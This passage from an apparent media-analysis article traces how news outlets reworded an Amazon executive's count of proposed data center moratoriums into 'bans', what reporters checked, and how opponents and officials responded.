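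Osmonbekov cited a March poll by the Washington Post and the Schar School in which only 35% of Virginians said they would be comfortable with a new data center there. Virginia has more experience with data centers than any other state, so the discomfort is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity.

### How "moratoriums being considered" became "bans"

News outlets reported different versions of Garman's count of moratoriums. The table includes Сизов's Ukrainian article, *Amazon реагує на негативну реакцію центрів обробки даних, порушуючи угоди про нерозголошення* (2026), and Udinmwen's TechRadar news story, *US could be writing its own losing ticket* (2026).

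| Date | Source | Wording | Change from the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Garman | "over 100 data center moratoriums being considered" | |
| 2 October | D'Innocenzio | Over 100 moratoriums "being considered" | None |
| 5 October | TechSpot | More than 100 moratoriums "being considered" | None |
| 5 October | Uko | "100 proposed bans" | A pause becomes a ban |
| 5 October | Сизов | A moratorium on more than 100 data centers | The number now counts data centers |
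| 7 October | Udinmwen | "100+ local data center bans" | The bans seem to exist already |
| 7 October | TechRadar feature | "100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage" | A pause becomes a ban, and "could" becomes "will" |

Most readers will take a "ban" to be permanent unless told otherwise. The word suits headlines because it is short and familiar. It also isn't plainly false, since a moratorium is a kind of temporary ban, and The Information had already used "bans" for both temporary and permanent ones in August.

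Calling the pauses "bans" makes Garman's argument look stronger than it is. One of its weak points is the idea that a pause of six months or a year would have consequences lasting generations. That would be much more plausible if local governments were really proposing 100 permanent bans. The outlets that wrote "bans" weren't necessarily friendly to Amazon. The summary of Udinmwen's story gives the company's warning about the AI lead, then says it "dangles $1 billion" at the towns that host data centers. "Dangles" implies bait, which is partly fair, since a town that turns Amazon away gets nothing from a fund for host communities.

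TechRadar also gave Udinmwen's story different headlines for Apple News and social media. The Apple News headline mentions the bans, the pledge and an attempt "to defuse AI backlash", while the social media one mentions only that Amazon is set to spend $1 billion in towns where its data centers operate.

The TechRadar feature opens with more than 100 communities "considering moratoriums", which is close to what Garman wrote. The alarming version appears only in the headline, and editors often write headlines after the reporter has finished. The headline also quotes Garman as writing "lasts generations", though he wrote "would last generations".

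Tom's Hardware and TechRadar both belong to the British publisher Future, so the three headlines with "bans" may reflect one company's habits more than wide agreement among journalists. Woollacott, writing for ITPro, another Future site, kept "moratoriums", but the word links to an article on why Singapore stopped building data centers, which could not help readers check a count of American measures. Osmonbekov linked to a better source, Interconnected Capital's research on the moratoriums, but mistakenly described the moratoriums as "under construction" in the same sentence.

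The Ukrainian version looks like a translation error, since "over 100 data center moratoriums" could easily turn into a moratorium on over 100 data centers. Сизов's article is probably a translation of a TechCrunch report, because it carries TechCrunch's photograph and several links to that site. Its headline has a worse mistake, as it reads as though Amazon were breaching its nondisclosure agreements, when the company had said it would stop using them with government agencies.

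Some outlets also dropped qualifiers from Garman's remark on foreign misinformation. He wrote that there were "widespread reports" of "various countries" spreading it. Woollacott's headline left out the reports, presented the claim as Garman's own and changed "various countries" to "hostile nations". An hour later Tom's Hardware published Uko's article with a summary that also left out the reports. The line under ITPro's headline uses "claims", a more skeptical verb than "warns", but applies it to a stronger statement than Garman made. TechSpot mentioned the reports, and Gil quoted the whole sentence.

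### What reporters checked

The French news site 24matins did the most to test Garman's figures. Its 5 October article on persistent distrust of data centers mentioned the water used to make electricity and chips, and the watchdog's finding about prices on the PJM grid. These objections are sound and can be understood without a technical background.

It was less careful about pollution. It reported Garman's complaint that opponents quote the maximum emissions in a permit, such as the one for Amazon's gas plant in Texas, and his reply that generators sit idle 99.9% of the time. That may be true of backup generators, but it isn't evidence that the gas plant will emit less than its permit allows.

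Gil didn't check the water or electricity figures, but put "myths" in quotation marks and compared the fund with Amazon's much larger capital spending. Amazon did not immediately respond to Gil's request for comment. D'Innocenzio gave the same spending figure but didn't compare it with the fund.

D'Innocenzio, Gil, TechSpot and 24matins all repeated the claim that the moratoriums could make the US lose the AI race, and none of them examined it. They didn't ask how much construction the 100 measures would stop, or consult anyone who studies competition with China. A reporter can check a water figure in an afternoon, but this claim is harder to check because it depends on chips, electricity and several uncertain forecasts. Still, it was the most serious claim in the post and the source of most of the headlines. Asking Amazon how many of its planned sites were in those 100 places would have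 helped readers judge it.

### How people replied

The coverage contained very few direct replies to Garman. D'Innocenzio, Gil and TechSpot quoted no opponent, local official or industry group responding to the post. 24matins and Сизов quoted the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich criticizing developers who announce projects after they have the permits. Her complaint fits the argument over secrecy well, but she had made it by the end of May, so it can't be a reply to Garman's October post.

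The politicians in the coverage had also taken their positions earlier. TechSpot noted that Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican running for governor of Ohio, had backed a moratorium there and Mike Rogers had backed one in Michigan, while President Trump said that protesters were "making a mistake". Ramaswamy and Rogers are Trump allies, so Garman could not count on the president's party to oppose moratoriums.

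Later responses mostly concerned the nondisclosure agreements. April Lipscomb, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told WSB-TV in November that people in Georgia and across the country "really have been demanding more transparency". Lipscomb was responding to promises from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and did not address the AI race. Amazon's competitors Google and Meta responded with the promises of openness that Cooter reported.

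Garman answered the opposition on the *A16z Show* with his point about Netflix, but in Virginia Amazon gave in. Osmonbekov had reported on 5 October that Loudoun County officials were objecting to an 800,000-square-foot Amazon project on a former George Washington University campus. Amazon dropped the project less than three weeks later, after talks with the county.
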